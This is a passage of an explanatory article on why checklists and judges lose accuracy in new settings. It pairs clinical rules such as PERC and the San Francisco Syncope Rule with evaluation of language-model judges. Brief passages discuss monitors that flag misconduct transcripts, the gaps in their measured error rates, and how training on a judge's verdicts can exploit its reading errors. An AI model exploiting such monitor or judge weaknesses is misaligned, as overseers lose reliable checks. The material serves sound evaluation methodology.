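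Narrower questions can improve agreement. Van Calster and colleagues also describe eight radiologists who looked at scans of 100 patients with liver cancer. Kappa was between 0.42 and 0.47 for four specific features, each marked present or absent, and 0.24 for the radiologists' overall estimate of the risk that the cancer had invaded small blood vessels. The comparison somewhat favours the specific features because the overall estimate used a five-point scale, which leaves more room to disagree.

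### What an item measures at each site

Even questions that sound factual can get different answers at different sites. Wynants, Timmerman and colleagues (2013), in *Screening for data clustering in multicenter studies*, analysed records of 2,407 patients with ovarian or tubal tumours, collected by 40 physicians at 19 hospitals in eight countries. Only one physician examined each patient, so the team could not calculate kappa. They instead fitted a model that accounted for tumour type and estimated how much of the remaining variation lay between physicians. The share was 2.2% for the patient's age, 25.1% for the amount of fluid in the space behind the womb, and 20.0% for whether the patient was using hormonal therapy.

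For a yes/no item, a share of 20% means that a physician one standard deviation above the average records "yes" at about 2.5 times the usual odds, for patients with the same type of tumour. Van Calster and colleagues report that the proportion of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from about 0 to 20%. A follow-up survey found that physicians with high rates had asked about hormonal therapy more thoroughly, and that physicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Prescribing habits may also differ between countries, and this analysis cannot separate those differences from differences in recording.

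A model that reads images directly doesn't depend on a doctor's answers, but it can learn features of the site instead of the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays and tested it on 5,970 others. Its c-statistic was 0.78. The team then built test sets in which the patients without fractures increasingly resembled those with fractures:

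| How the team chose patients without fractures | c-statistic |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital data, such as the scanner and the priority of the order | 0.52 |

In the last test set the model did no better than chance. It had apparently learned to recognise which patients and hospital procedures went with fractures. Hospital data without the images predicted fractures with a c-statistic of 0.89, and a model could identify the scanner from the X-rays almost perfectly.

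The drop to 0.67 may not be a problem for a new hospital, since recent falls go with hip fractures everywhere. The drop to 0.52 is more worrying, because another hospital may use its scanners for different patients. Internal validation could not have revealed this weakness, because the randomly chosen test images came from the same scanners as the training images. Other models may not share it. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an earlier hip-fracture model, its c-statistic stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

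### How better measurement can make a rule worse

Doctors at a new hospital may also measure an item more carefully than the doctors who supplied the original data. Van Calster and colleagues warn that this can make a rule perform worse. For example, a rule might assign a 30% risk of disease to patients with swelling and 5% to those without. Doctors at the original hospital were in a hurry and recorded only obvious swelling. Doctors at the new hospital see identical patients but also record mild swelling.

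| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling recorded in diseased patients | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Swelling recorded in healthy patients | 140 of 900 | 320 of 900 |
| Actual risk with swelling | 30% | 20% |
| Actual risk without swelling | 5% | 3.3% |

The rule now predicts 150 cases of disease among 1,000 patients instead of the actual 100, because its risks were estimated from the hurried examination. If swelling leads to a scan, 320 healthy patients get one, up from 140. Sensitivity also rises, from 60% to 80%, and Youden's J is 0.44 at both hospitals, so swelling is as informative as before.

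Removing random mistakes has the opposite effect. If the original doctors sometimes recorded swelling in patients who had none, those patients lowered the average risk of the group recorded as having swelling, so the researchers gave swelling too small a weight. At a hospital that records swelling accurately, patients with swelling will then be at higher risk than the rule predicts.

### A language model as the reader

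When a language model judge applies a rubric, its verdict on one criterion can depend on what else is in the prompt. HealthBench asks about one criterion at a time. Asking about all of them in a single call takes less compute, and *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether the verdicts stay the same. The tests use four open-weight judges and HealthBench conversations with at most ten criteria each. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.78, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. For the least consistent judge, Llama 3.1 8B, all the verdicts matched in 8% of conversations.

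Random variation can't explain this, because each judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a run. Reordering the criteria or adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed verdicts.

The researchers then trained the judges to reproduce their one-at-a-time verdicts when reading all the criteria together. On a set of research questions, the share of cases in which all of Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, however, its agreement with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when reading all the criteria together fell from 77.3% to 73.1%, so greater consistency did not make it more accurate, at least if GPT-4.1 is a good reference. Before the training, it had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when reading the criteria together than when reading them separately.

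A related problem is the halo effect, in which a marker's general impression of an essay affects the marks for grammar, argument and everything else. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found this effect in language models that gave several sub-scores in one call. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. It is unclear whether models show more of it than trained human markers, because two ways of comparing them gave different answers.

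A judge's verdict may also depend more on the wording of a criterion than on the answer being graded. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the small model Qwen2.5-7B grade four models' answers to HealthBench questions. They then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and on "not met" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88. Always predicting the more common verdict would score 0.50.

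This result doesn't prove that the judge ignores the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers will fail a criterion that demands an exact drug dose, so even a perfect judge's verdicts on it would be predictable. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In one, another model wrote a pair of answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%, and gave the same verdict on both answers in the rest. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in 25%. The judge's Youden's J on these answers works out to 0.20.

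In the other test, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict correctly changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These results are very poor, but they come from a small judge released in 2024. The model that wrote the altered answers and criteria was also small, and some of its pairs may not have differed as intended, although the researchers inspected them. Developers can run the same test on a stronger judge before using it. This is especially important if they plan to train a model on the judge's verdicts, because training can exploit such reading errors.

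Some protocols try to make the reading more dependable by limiting the judge's freedom. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), Hong, Yao and colleagues describe one that works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a detailed checklist once. The software then locks that checklist, so that the judge uses exactly the same wording for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. The software checks where possible that the evidence is really there.
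3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts the answers to the human scale.

The team measured agreement with human scores using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. On a set of student essays, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the protocol reached 0.71, compared with 0.46 when the judge simply gave each essay a score. Part of this gain came from the third stage, since a similar conversion raised agreement for the simple scores to 0.54. Removing either the locked checklist or the evidence requirement alone lowered the protocol's agreement to 0.68. On a set of summaries, the full protocol reached 0.40, barely above the 0.39 for an existing checklist method with the same conversion.

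Checking that a judge's quotations appear in the source can catch invented evidence, but it can't show that a genuine quotation justifies the verdict. Locking the wording of a vague criterion also doesn't make it more precise.

### Whether a new judge is a new instrument

When a newer model comes out, developers often replace the judge and keep everything else the same. Sunkavalli compared 12 judges on 2,377 school essays, including 977 Brazilian practice essays marked from 0 to 1,000. All the judges' scores correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge gave 219 points more on average than the strictest. Scores shifted in all five pairs of older and newer models from the same developer, by up to 133 points. A school with a fixed pass mark would have seen different results for the same essays.

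Researchers can correct a constant shift in scores by adding or subtracting points, but other changes are harder to correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how the old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the 300 proposals the same score. Replacing its predecessor with it would have changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%.

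The new Mistral model could still tell good proposals from bad ones when asked to list their defects, and it wrote a different justification for each proposal. It failed when it turned its reading into a number. Rephrasing the prompt partly fixed this, and on code-review tasks the same model told good work from bad without trouble. A judge's results on one task and prompt are therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

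A newer or larger judge is not reliably more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on four sets of human judgements. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion one clearly improved accuracy on two of the sets. No later increase in size produced a clear gain, and neither did any step between four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models.

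For validation, a new judge model counts as a new instrument until someone has compared it with the old one on the same outputs. Some replacements will turn out to be harmless, but a developer can't tell which ones from the version number.

### Reference standards in medicine

An X-ray is a good reference standard for a broken ankle, and so is a follow-up call some weeks later for patients who had no X-ray. Even with a good reference standard, a study can have verification bias, which arises when the evaluator's verdict affects who gets the reference test.

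Suppose a rule flags 80 of 100 patients with fractures and 300 of 900 without. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 67%. Every flagged patient gets an X-ray, but only one in ten of the others does (2 with fractures and 60 without). Researchers who analyse only the X-rayed patients will count 82 fractures, 80 of them flagged, and report a sensitivity of 98%. They will also report a specificity of 17%, because most of the patients the rule correctly cleared are missing from their data.

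AI developers create the same bias when human reviewers read only the transcripts that a monitor has flagged. They can correct it by also checking a random sample of the unflagged cases and weighting it to represent all of them. In the ankle example, if the researchers chose the one in ten at random, the 2 missed fractures stand for 20, which brings the sensitivity back to 80%.

Incorporation bias arises when the reference standard includes the evaluator's verdict or some of its items. If the doctors who decide whether a patient had an embolism know the patient's Wells score, they may lean towards a diagnosis that fits it, and the score will look more accurate than it is. An AI rubric can look too accurate in the same way if experts see the judge's verdict before they give their own.

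For many conditions, the reference standard is an expert's opinion, and experts disagree. Van Calster and colleagues describe seven radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on 52 of the images, and they split four to three on 11. Kappa for pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormal cells.

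Studies may also define the outcome differently. In 27 reviewed studies of models that predict delirium, some researchers identified delirium from nurses' observations and others from formal tests or old charts, and they checked patients at different intervals. As a result, the recorded frequency of delirium varied widely, so a model that was well calibrated in one study could seem badly calibrated in another even if the patients were the same.

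### Experts, stronger models and planted flaws

AI evaluation usually has nothing like an X-ray to check a verdict against. Expert labels are the most common substitute, and HealthBench has an unusually large set of them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

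HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that match the physicians' with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also marks "met". Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always did so would have a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 matches the physicians about as well as one physician matches another.

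Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

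Expert labels can show whether a judge grades as a typical expert would, but not who is right when the judge and the expert differ. With two experts per case, there is often no majority. Hisada and colleagues therefore added a final ruling in their Japanese version of HealthBench. Their two physicians agreed with each other on 911 verdicts with a kappa of 0.51 and a balanced F1 (a measure like macro F1) of 0.756. The physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels. These higher scores don't mean that each physician was more accurate than their agreement suggests, because the final labels were partly their own.

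How much experts disagree can also depend on which model's answers they are grading. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians on the Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus. Agreement was poor (a macro F1 below 0.6) in more than 28% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 5% to 7% for the three models on which the groups agreed best. When two models are compared, the labels for one can therefore be more reliable than the labels for the other.

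Stronger models are much cheaper than experts, and a panel of them can label thousands of outputs in a day. A panel improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times, the correlations between its errors were between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's models and above 0.94 for Qwen3's. At a correlation of 0.7, their formula gives the three-judge panel an accuracy of 80.5%, barely better than a single judge. Panels that mixed models from different developers also did worse than independent errors would predict.

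Judges can also share a tendency to err in one direction. Hisada and colleagues tried nine candidate graders, and all nine gave scores below the physicians' final labels, so averaging them would have produced another strict grader. Comparison with a panel of models can show that a cheap judge reproduces the verdicts of more expensive ones, but somebody still has to check the panel against something else.

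Planted flaws avoid disagreement about the answer, because the tester knows what is wrong with each output. They directly measure sensitivity to those flaws but reveal much less about flaws nobody thought to plant. Asgari and colleagues found that their handwritten checks missed every unplanned omission. An output without a planted flaw may also contain a natural one, in which case a correct alarm counts as a false one.

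Constructed examples can also make comparisons between judges misleading. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a test set that included specially chosen clean and flawed proposals. On ordinary proposals the difference was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

### When the judge and the reference share errors

Studies usually report how often a judge agrees with its reference standard. This figure understates the judge's accuracy if the judge and the reference make errors independently. For example, if each is right 90% of the time, they agree in only 82% of cases, including the 1% in which both are wrong. If they make the same errors, agreement overstates the judge's accuracy.

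Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a medical error. In 60 of them, the error is an outdated dose that the judge and the reference model both learned from the same old documents. Both catch the other 40 errors and raise no false alarms. They agree on every answer, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 100%, although it is really 40%. Suppose a better judge catches all 100 errors. It agrees with the reference on only 94% of answers, and its 60 additional catches count as false alarms. A developer who chose the judge with the higher agreement would get the one that misses most of the errors. Statistical methods that correct a judge's scores for its known errors would not help, because they also assume the reference labels are correct.

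In healthcare, few studies could detect such a problem. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, April 2026) covers 49 studies that used language models as judges. Thirteen had no human evaluators, and the median number of evaluators was two (three among the studies that had any). Thirty-six did not test the judge for any kind of bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers from its own model family. None tested whether the judge's verdicts stayed stable over time. OpenAI's GPT models served as judges in 36 studies and were the only judges in 27, so GPT models may often have graded other GPT models' answers.

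The agreement figures in the review vary widely by task, from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as checking clinical documents to 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, though the studies used different measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of 134 studies, also found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many studies and large differences between tasks.

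Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend choosing a judge from a different model family than the system it grades. This probably helps with a model's preference for its own style. But models from different developers are trained on much of the same public text, and the mixed panels that Yang and colleagues tested still made correlated errors. Human experts can also share errors with a model if both rely on the same outdated guideline. Checking doses against a current drug reference would expose the 60 shared errors in the example, no matter how many models and physicians had judged the answers sound.

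## Why error rates change in a new population

A checklist's error rates can change in a new population even when everyone interprets the items the same way and the reference standard is sound. Bad cases may become more common or rarer, cases may become more alike or more varied, and bad cases may become harder to tell from good ones. These changes often occur together, but they affect different measures of accuracy and require different fixes.

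### How common the bad cases are

Emergency doctors test many people for pulmonary embolism, because it can kill and its symptoms, such as chest pain and breathlessness, are common. The usual blood test, D-dimer, is often positive in people without a clot, and a positive result leads to a CT scan. In 2004 researchers derived the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria, or PERC, to spare low-risk patients both tests. The doctor checks whether the patient is 50 or older, has a pulse of 100 or more, has blood oxygen below 95%, is coughing up blood, takes oestrogen, has had a clot before, has had major surgery or trauma in the past four weeks, or has one swollen leg. If all eight answers are no, the patient needs neither test.

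Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, tested the eight-question rule on 8,138 patients at 12 American hospitals and one in New Zealand. Within 45 days, 6.9% of the patients were found to have a clot in the lungs or a deep vein. The researchers counted a patient as cleared if all eight answers were no and the doctor had put the chance of an embolism below 15%. Of the 1,666 patients who met both conditions, 15 had a clot and one other died, a combined rate of 1.0%. The two conditions together had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 21.9%. The eight questions alone had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 25.4%. Singh and Parsaik (2012), in *Pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC) in pulmonary embolism—revisited*, pooled 13 groups totaling 14,844 patients and found a sensitivity of 97% and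 a specificity of 22% for the questions alone.

The chance that a cleared patient has an embolism anyway depends on what share of the people tested have one. The table shows 10,000 patients in two places, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 22% in both.

| | 7% have an embolism | 25% have an embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an embolism | 700 | 2,500 |
| Of these, cleared (3%) | 21 | 75 |
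| Patients without an embolism | 9,300 | 7,500 |
| Of these, cleared (22%) | 2,046 | 1,650 |
| Risk after a clear result | 21 of 2,067, or 1.0% | 75 of 1,725, or 4.3% |

The same count written with letters is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the prevalence, meaning the share of cases that are bad, then

**risk after a clear result = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]**

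Kline and colleagues estimated that testing for an embolism does more harm than good when a patient's risk is below about 2%. With these error rates, the risk after a clear result reaches 2% when 13% of the patients assessed with the rule have an embolism. Above that prevalence, a hospital would send home patients who should have been tested, even though the rule's sensitivity hasn't changed. Kline and colleagues warned that prevalence might be too high elsewhere and advised hospitals to pilot the rule before adopting it.

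The European study *Pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC) rule does not safely exclude pulmonary embolism* (Hugli, Righini et al., 2011) applied the rule retrospectively to 1,675 patients from six emergency departments, of whom 21.3% had an embolism. Of the patients the rule cleared, 5.4% had one. Bayes' rule with the pooled error rates predicts 3.6%, so prevalence explains much of the increase but perhaps not all of it.

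Even when PERC's negative likelihood ratio is stable, the risk among the patients it clears rises with prevalence. Singh and Parsaik nevertheless concluded that PERC works in low-risk patients irrespective of prevalence, because its sensitivity and negative likelihood ratio hardly differed between populations. Their ratios are 0.16 for studies with a prevalence below 10% and 0.19 for the others, which give a risk after a clear result of 1.2% at a prevalence of 7% and 6% at a prevalence of 25%. They also report that missed cases made up 0.3% of everyone tested. As a share of the patients cleared, the figure would be at least 1.4%.

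The objection to the European results is that they came from the wrong patients. In *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015) point out that Hugli's study, and another that found embolisms in 6.7% of cleared patients, included people whom doctors thought quite likely to have one. When Hugli and colleagues looked separately at patients with a low score on a standard risk scale, the figure was no better, at 6.4%. Freund and colleagues reply that this scale covers many of the same things as PERC. A patient who answers no to all eight PERC questions will usually score low on the scale too, so it adds little. A doctor's overall impression can draw on other information, and in Kline's study it separated patients into groups with embolism prevalences of 3.0%, 10.4% and 31.1%.

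The PROPER trial, published as *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018), tested PERC on 1,916 patients whom doctors at 14 French emergency departments judged to be at low risk. Each department used PERC for one period and ordinary testing for another. In the PERC periods, one patient out of 962 (0.1%) had an embolism that doctors discovered only during the next three months, compared with none in the ordinary periods. In the PERC periods 13% of patients had a CT scan, compared with 23% in the ordinary periods.

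Doctors in PROPER initially diagnosed an embolism in 2.7% of patients in the ordinary periods. At that prevalence, Bayes' rule predicts a risk of about 0.4% after a clear result, so PROPER and Hugli's study are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. PROPER also counted misses more leniently, because an untested patient whose small clot caused no trouble for three months would not be counted as a miss. Doctors found 14 embolisms at the first visit in the PERC group and 26 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, or some of it could be small clots that went undiagnosed in the PERC group.

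Prevalence among tested patients can change within a country as doctors change whom they test. According to Freund and colleagues, the share of tested American patients who had an embolism fell from 30% to below 10% as doctors began to test people on weaker suspicion.

Machine-learning researchers call a change in prevalence alone "label shift." It happens to an AI checklist when a developer validates it on a test set full of planted flaws and then runs it on ordinary traffic, where flaws are rare and most alarms may be false. If a developer instead moves a release checklist from a strong model to a cheaper one that makes more mistakes, a larger share of the outputs that pass will be flawed, which is the problem PERC had in Europe. When only prevalence has changed, the developer needs only an estimate of how common flaws are to calculate the new predictive values with Bayes' rule.

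### How varied the cases are

A rule can also become worse at ranking patients while still predicting every patient's risk correctly. The table shows two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 patients and an overall prevalence of 30%. A rule sorts the patients into three groups, and its predicted risks are exactly correct at both hospitals.

| Predicted and actual risk | Varied hospital: patients (diseased) | Uniform hospital: patients (diseased) |
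|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 (40) | 100 (10) |
| 30% | 200 (60) | 800 (240) |
| 50% | 400 (200) | 100 (50) |
| c-statistic | 0.73 | 0.59 |

At the varied hospital, many of the pairs in the c-statistic match a diseased patient from the top group with a healthy one from the bottom group, and the rule ranks these correctly. At the uniform hospital, both patients in most pairs come from the middle group, so the rule cannot tell them apart.

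Sensitivity also changes. If doctors treat only the top group, they reach 200 of the 300 diseased patients at the varied hospital but 50 of the 300 at the uniform one. Specificity is 71% at the varied hospital and 93% at the uniform one. Inspecting the rule's items or weights would not reveal a mistake.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, produced the same effect in a simulation. They built a model with one predictor and tested it in a new population where the predictor had the same effect but a quarter less spread. The c-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88.

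Researchers use the model-based c-statistic to tell this harmless kind of fall from a real fault in the model. They assume the model's predicted risk for each new patient is correct and draw at least 100 random outcomes per patient with that probability. They then calculate the c-statistic from these outcomes, which shows how a perfectly valid model would score on these patients. In the simulation, this value was also about 0.88, so the narrower mix of patients explained the whole fall.

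A second simulation gives more reason not to rely on the c-statistic alone. The new population was more varied, but the predictor's effect was a third weaker, so the model's weight for it was wrong. The effects of these two changes on the c-statistic cancelled out, and it stayed at 0.92. A valid model would have reached 0.96 on those patients.

Real data show both patterns. Nieboer and colleagues used data from one trial to build a model predicting death within six months of a brain injury. Its c-statistic was 0.71 in that trial and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one study the model scored 0.68 where a valid model would have scored 0.69, so its score was lower than in the original trial because the patients were more alike. In another it scored 0.69 where a valid model would have scored 0.77. The researchers found that wrong weights had a substantial influence in this study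 and several others.

The best general estimate of how much case mix matters comes from a study of 104 prediction models for cardiovascular disease, cited by Van Calster and colleagues. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in the data used to build the models and 0.64 in new data. After adjustment for the mix of patients, it was 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from the new patients being more alike, and the rest from the models fitting them less well. Case mix may explain less of the fall elsewhere, because the new data came from clinical trials, which tend to admit similar patients.

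AI developers create a more uniform population whenever they use a judge to choose between outputs of similar quality. Suppose a developer has shown that a judge ranks answers from a mixture of weak and strong models much as experts do. The developer then has one model write 16 answers to the same question and asks the judge to pick the best. Most of the easy comparisons are gone, so agreement with experts will probably fall even if the judge assesses each answer as well as before. The same thing happens when developers use a benchmark that once separated good models from poor ones to compare several leading models. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs have changed but the chance that an input with given features is bad has not.

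### How hard the cases are to tell apart

In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many diagnostic tests, including a blood test for bowel cancer, had excellent early results but later proved almost useless. They found that early studies often compared plainly ill people with plainly well ones. A test can separate those groups easily and still fail on patients with early disease or with a different illness that has similar symptoms, a problem known as the spectrum effect.

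If a rule catches 95% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones, its overall sensitivity is the average of those two rates, weighted by how many of each cancer the study included. Specificity is likewise an average over people without the condition, including healthy people and people with other diseases. A published sensitivity therefore depends on the patients studied as well as on the rule.

Many textbook calculations, including the PERC table above, hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. Mariska Leeflang and colleagues checked this assumption in 2013 with data from 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

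One likely reason is referral. A general practitioner refers only the patients who look as if they might have the disease. The clinic therefore sees a higher proportion of patients with the disease, and the patients it sees without the disease resemble those who have it.

PERC follows this pattern closely. In *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022) combined the individual records of 35,248 patients from 23 studies. They could test PERC in two of the settings and counted patients as cleared only if a version of the Wells score was also low.

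| | Patients who came to emergency care on their own | Patients referred by another doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of embolism | 7% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Specificity | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| Share of patients cleared | 21% | 10% |
| Embolism among those cleared | 1.1% | 6.0% |

The rule caught a slightly larger share of embolisms among the referred patients, but a negative result was five times as likely to be wrong. If specificity had stayed the same, the risk of embolism after a negative result, calculated with Bayes' rule, would be about 2.6% for referred patients. Their lower specificity raises the calculated risk to 4.8%, and the remaining difference from the observed risk is within the margin of error.

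Age probably explains much of the lower specificity. Across the studies, patients without an embolism had a median age of 46 if they came on their own and 56 if another doctor had referred them. PERC counts an age of 50 or over as a reason to test, so more than half of the referred patients without an embolism would fail on that item alone.

This also helps explain the figures from Hugli and colleagues. Their percentages imply that the rule cleared about 221 patients, 12 of whom had an embolism, giving a sensitivity of about 97%, as in America, but a specificity of only 16%. The rule missed no more embolisms than expected, but it cleared fewer patients without an embolism, so the missed embolisms made up a larger share of the patients it cleared.

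For AI checklists, the most important change of this kind is the move to a stronger model with subtler flaws. Suppose a checklist catches 90% of blatant flaws and 40% of subtle ones, and an old and a new model each write 1,000 outputs.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant flaws | 80 | 10 |
| Subtle flaws | 20 | 40 |
| Flaws caught | 72 + 8 = 80 | 9 + 16 = 25 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
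| Flawed outputs that pass | 20 | 25 |

The new model makes half as many mistakes, but the evaluator misses more of them. A developer watching the alarms would see them fall from 80 to 25 and might well overestimate the improvement.

Good outputs can also become harder to classify correctly. Some monitoring systems use a cheap filter to select suspicious transcripts and a more expensive judge to read them. The innocent transcripts that reach the judge are those that look like misconduct, such as legitimate security work, just as the healthy patients a general practitioner refers to a clinic are those who seem ill. Measuring the judge's specificity on random traffic will therefore overstate its specificity in use, so the developer has to measure it on transcripts the filter has selected.

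### The San Francisco Syncope Rule

Syncope, or fainting, is usually harmless but occasionally signals a dangerous heart rhythm or internal bleeding, so hospitals admit many patients to be safe. *Derivation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2004) studied 684 visits for fainting or near-fainting to one university hospital, 79 of which were followed by a serious outcome within seven days. The study considered 50 possible predictors, removed those on which doctors disagreed too often, and used recursive partitioning to find a small set that identified nearly everyone at risk.

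The resulting rule has five items: a history of congestive heart failure, a haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) below 30%, an abnormal electrocardiogram, shortness of breath, and a systolic blood pressure below 90. A patient with any of them counts as high risk. Its sensitivity was 96% and its specificity 62%.

The team then tested the rule on later patients and reported the results in *Prospective validation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2006). According to a summary in JournalFeed's *Playing CHESS with syncope*, the rule had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 56% among 791 patients, 53 of whom had a serious outcome that was not apparent at first. It could have reduced admissions by 24%. Because the patients came from the same institution, the study tested reproducibility more than transportability.

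*Failure to validate the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2008) reports an independent test of the rule on 713 patients at another university hospital. The rule missed 16 of 61 serious outcomes, a sensitivity of 74%, and its specificity was 57%. About 4% of the patients whom the rule called low-risk had a serious outcome, compared with less than 1% in the original study. Prevalence cannot explain this increase, because serious outcomes were less common at the new hospital.

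Across 12 studies, including the original, with 5,316 patients in total, the rule's pooled sensitivity is 87% and its specificity is 52%. Sensitivity varied widely, with no serious outcomes missed in one study and 48% missed in another. In a new study, it can be expected to fall anywhere between 55% and 98%, and that range is too wide for a hospital to rely on.

Overfitting probably contributed, given 50 candidate predictors and 79 serious outcomes. But it doesn't explain why the rule did so well on new patients at the hospital where it was developed, so something there must have differed from other places.

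The best-documented difference is in how teams applied the electrocardiogram item. Dangerous heart rhythms were the most common outcome the rule missed, including half of the 16 missed in the 2008 study. The rule's developers later explained that the item covers every available electrocardiogram and any heart monitoring in the emergency department. Some teams had apparently looked only at the first recording, so a rhythm that appeared on the monitor an hour later counted as a miss instead of a positive item. In one study, four of the five missed cases involved abnormal rhythms, and counting the monitor's findings would have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 96%. None of the later studies applied the rule exactly as its developers had first stated it, so part of the decline came from how teams interpreted the rule rather than from the new population.

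The spectrum effect may explain another part of the change. *Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients* notes that the syncope rules of that period all came from data that included people whose serious condition was found during the emergency visit. Someone who arrives with heavy bleeding, for example, is likely to have low blood pressure and a low haematocrit, and a doctor would admit him without a rule. Including such patients raises a rule's sensitivity and favours items that detect obvious illness. Later studies that leave them out test the rule on harder cases.

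But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. The 2006 study counted only outcomes that were not apparent at first, and the rule still identified 98% of them. Three other studies compared the rule's performance in all patients with its performance in those with no evident cause for fainting. The rule did worse in patients with no evident cause in two of these studies and better in the other.

Restricting the rule to patients without an evident cause lowers the estimated risk of a serious outcome after a clear result from at most 5% to at most 2%, because fewer of these patients have serious outcomes. This is the effect of prevalence again, and it can occur without any improvement in the rule.

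The studies also defined serious outcomes differently, and some were retrospective. Twelve studies are too few to separate so many possible causes, and no analysis has done so. *A Narrative Review of Syncope Decision Rules* adds another cause, which could vary between communities. Patients without health insurance may have undiagnosed heart disease. They will truthfully answer no when asked about heart failure, so the rule will underestimate their risk.

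### How often prediction models hold up elsewhere

The syncope rule has been tested unusually often. A registry at Tufts University collects prediction models for cardiovascular disease, and *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* reports how often 1,382 of them had been externally validated. By March 2017, researchers had published 2,030 external validations of these models. One model had 94, while 807 models (58%) had none.

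The Tufts team also asked whether models do better on patients who resemble those they were developed on. They first used one general scheme to judge how closely two groups of patients were related, but it did not properly distinguish people having a heart attack from people who had survived one within the past month or many years earlier. They therefore wrote separate criteria for each of the ten most common conditions. An AI developer who describes two sets of conversations as "medical" may overlook differences just as large.

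The table shows the median loss of discrimination, as measured by the c-statistic. The percentages are evidently relative to a baseline of 0.5, the c-statistic of random guessing, since a 55% loss measured from zero would leave a typical model worse than chance. On this scale, a model whose c-statistic falls from 0.80 to 0.75 has lost 17% of its discrimination.

| How the new patients compared with the original ones | Published validations | The Tufts team's own tests | Own tests, after allowing for case mix |
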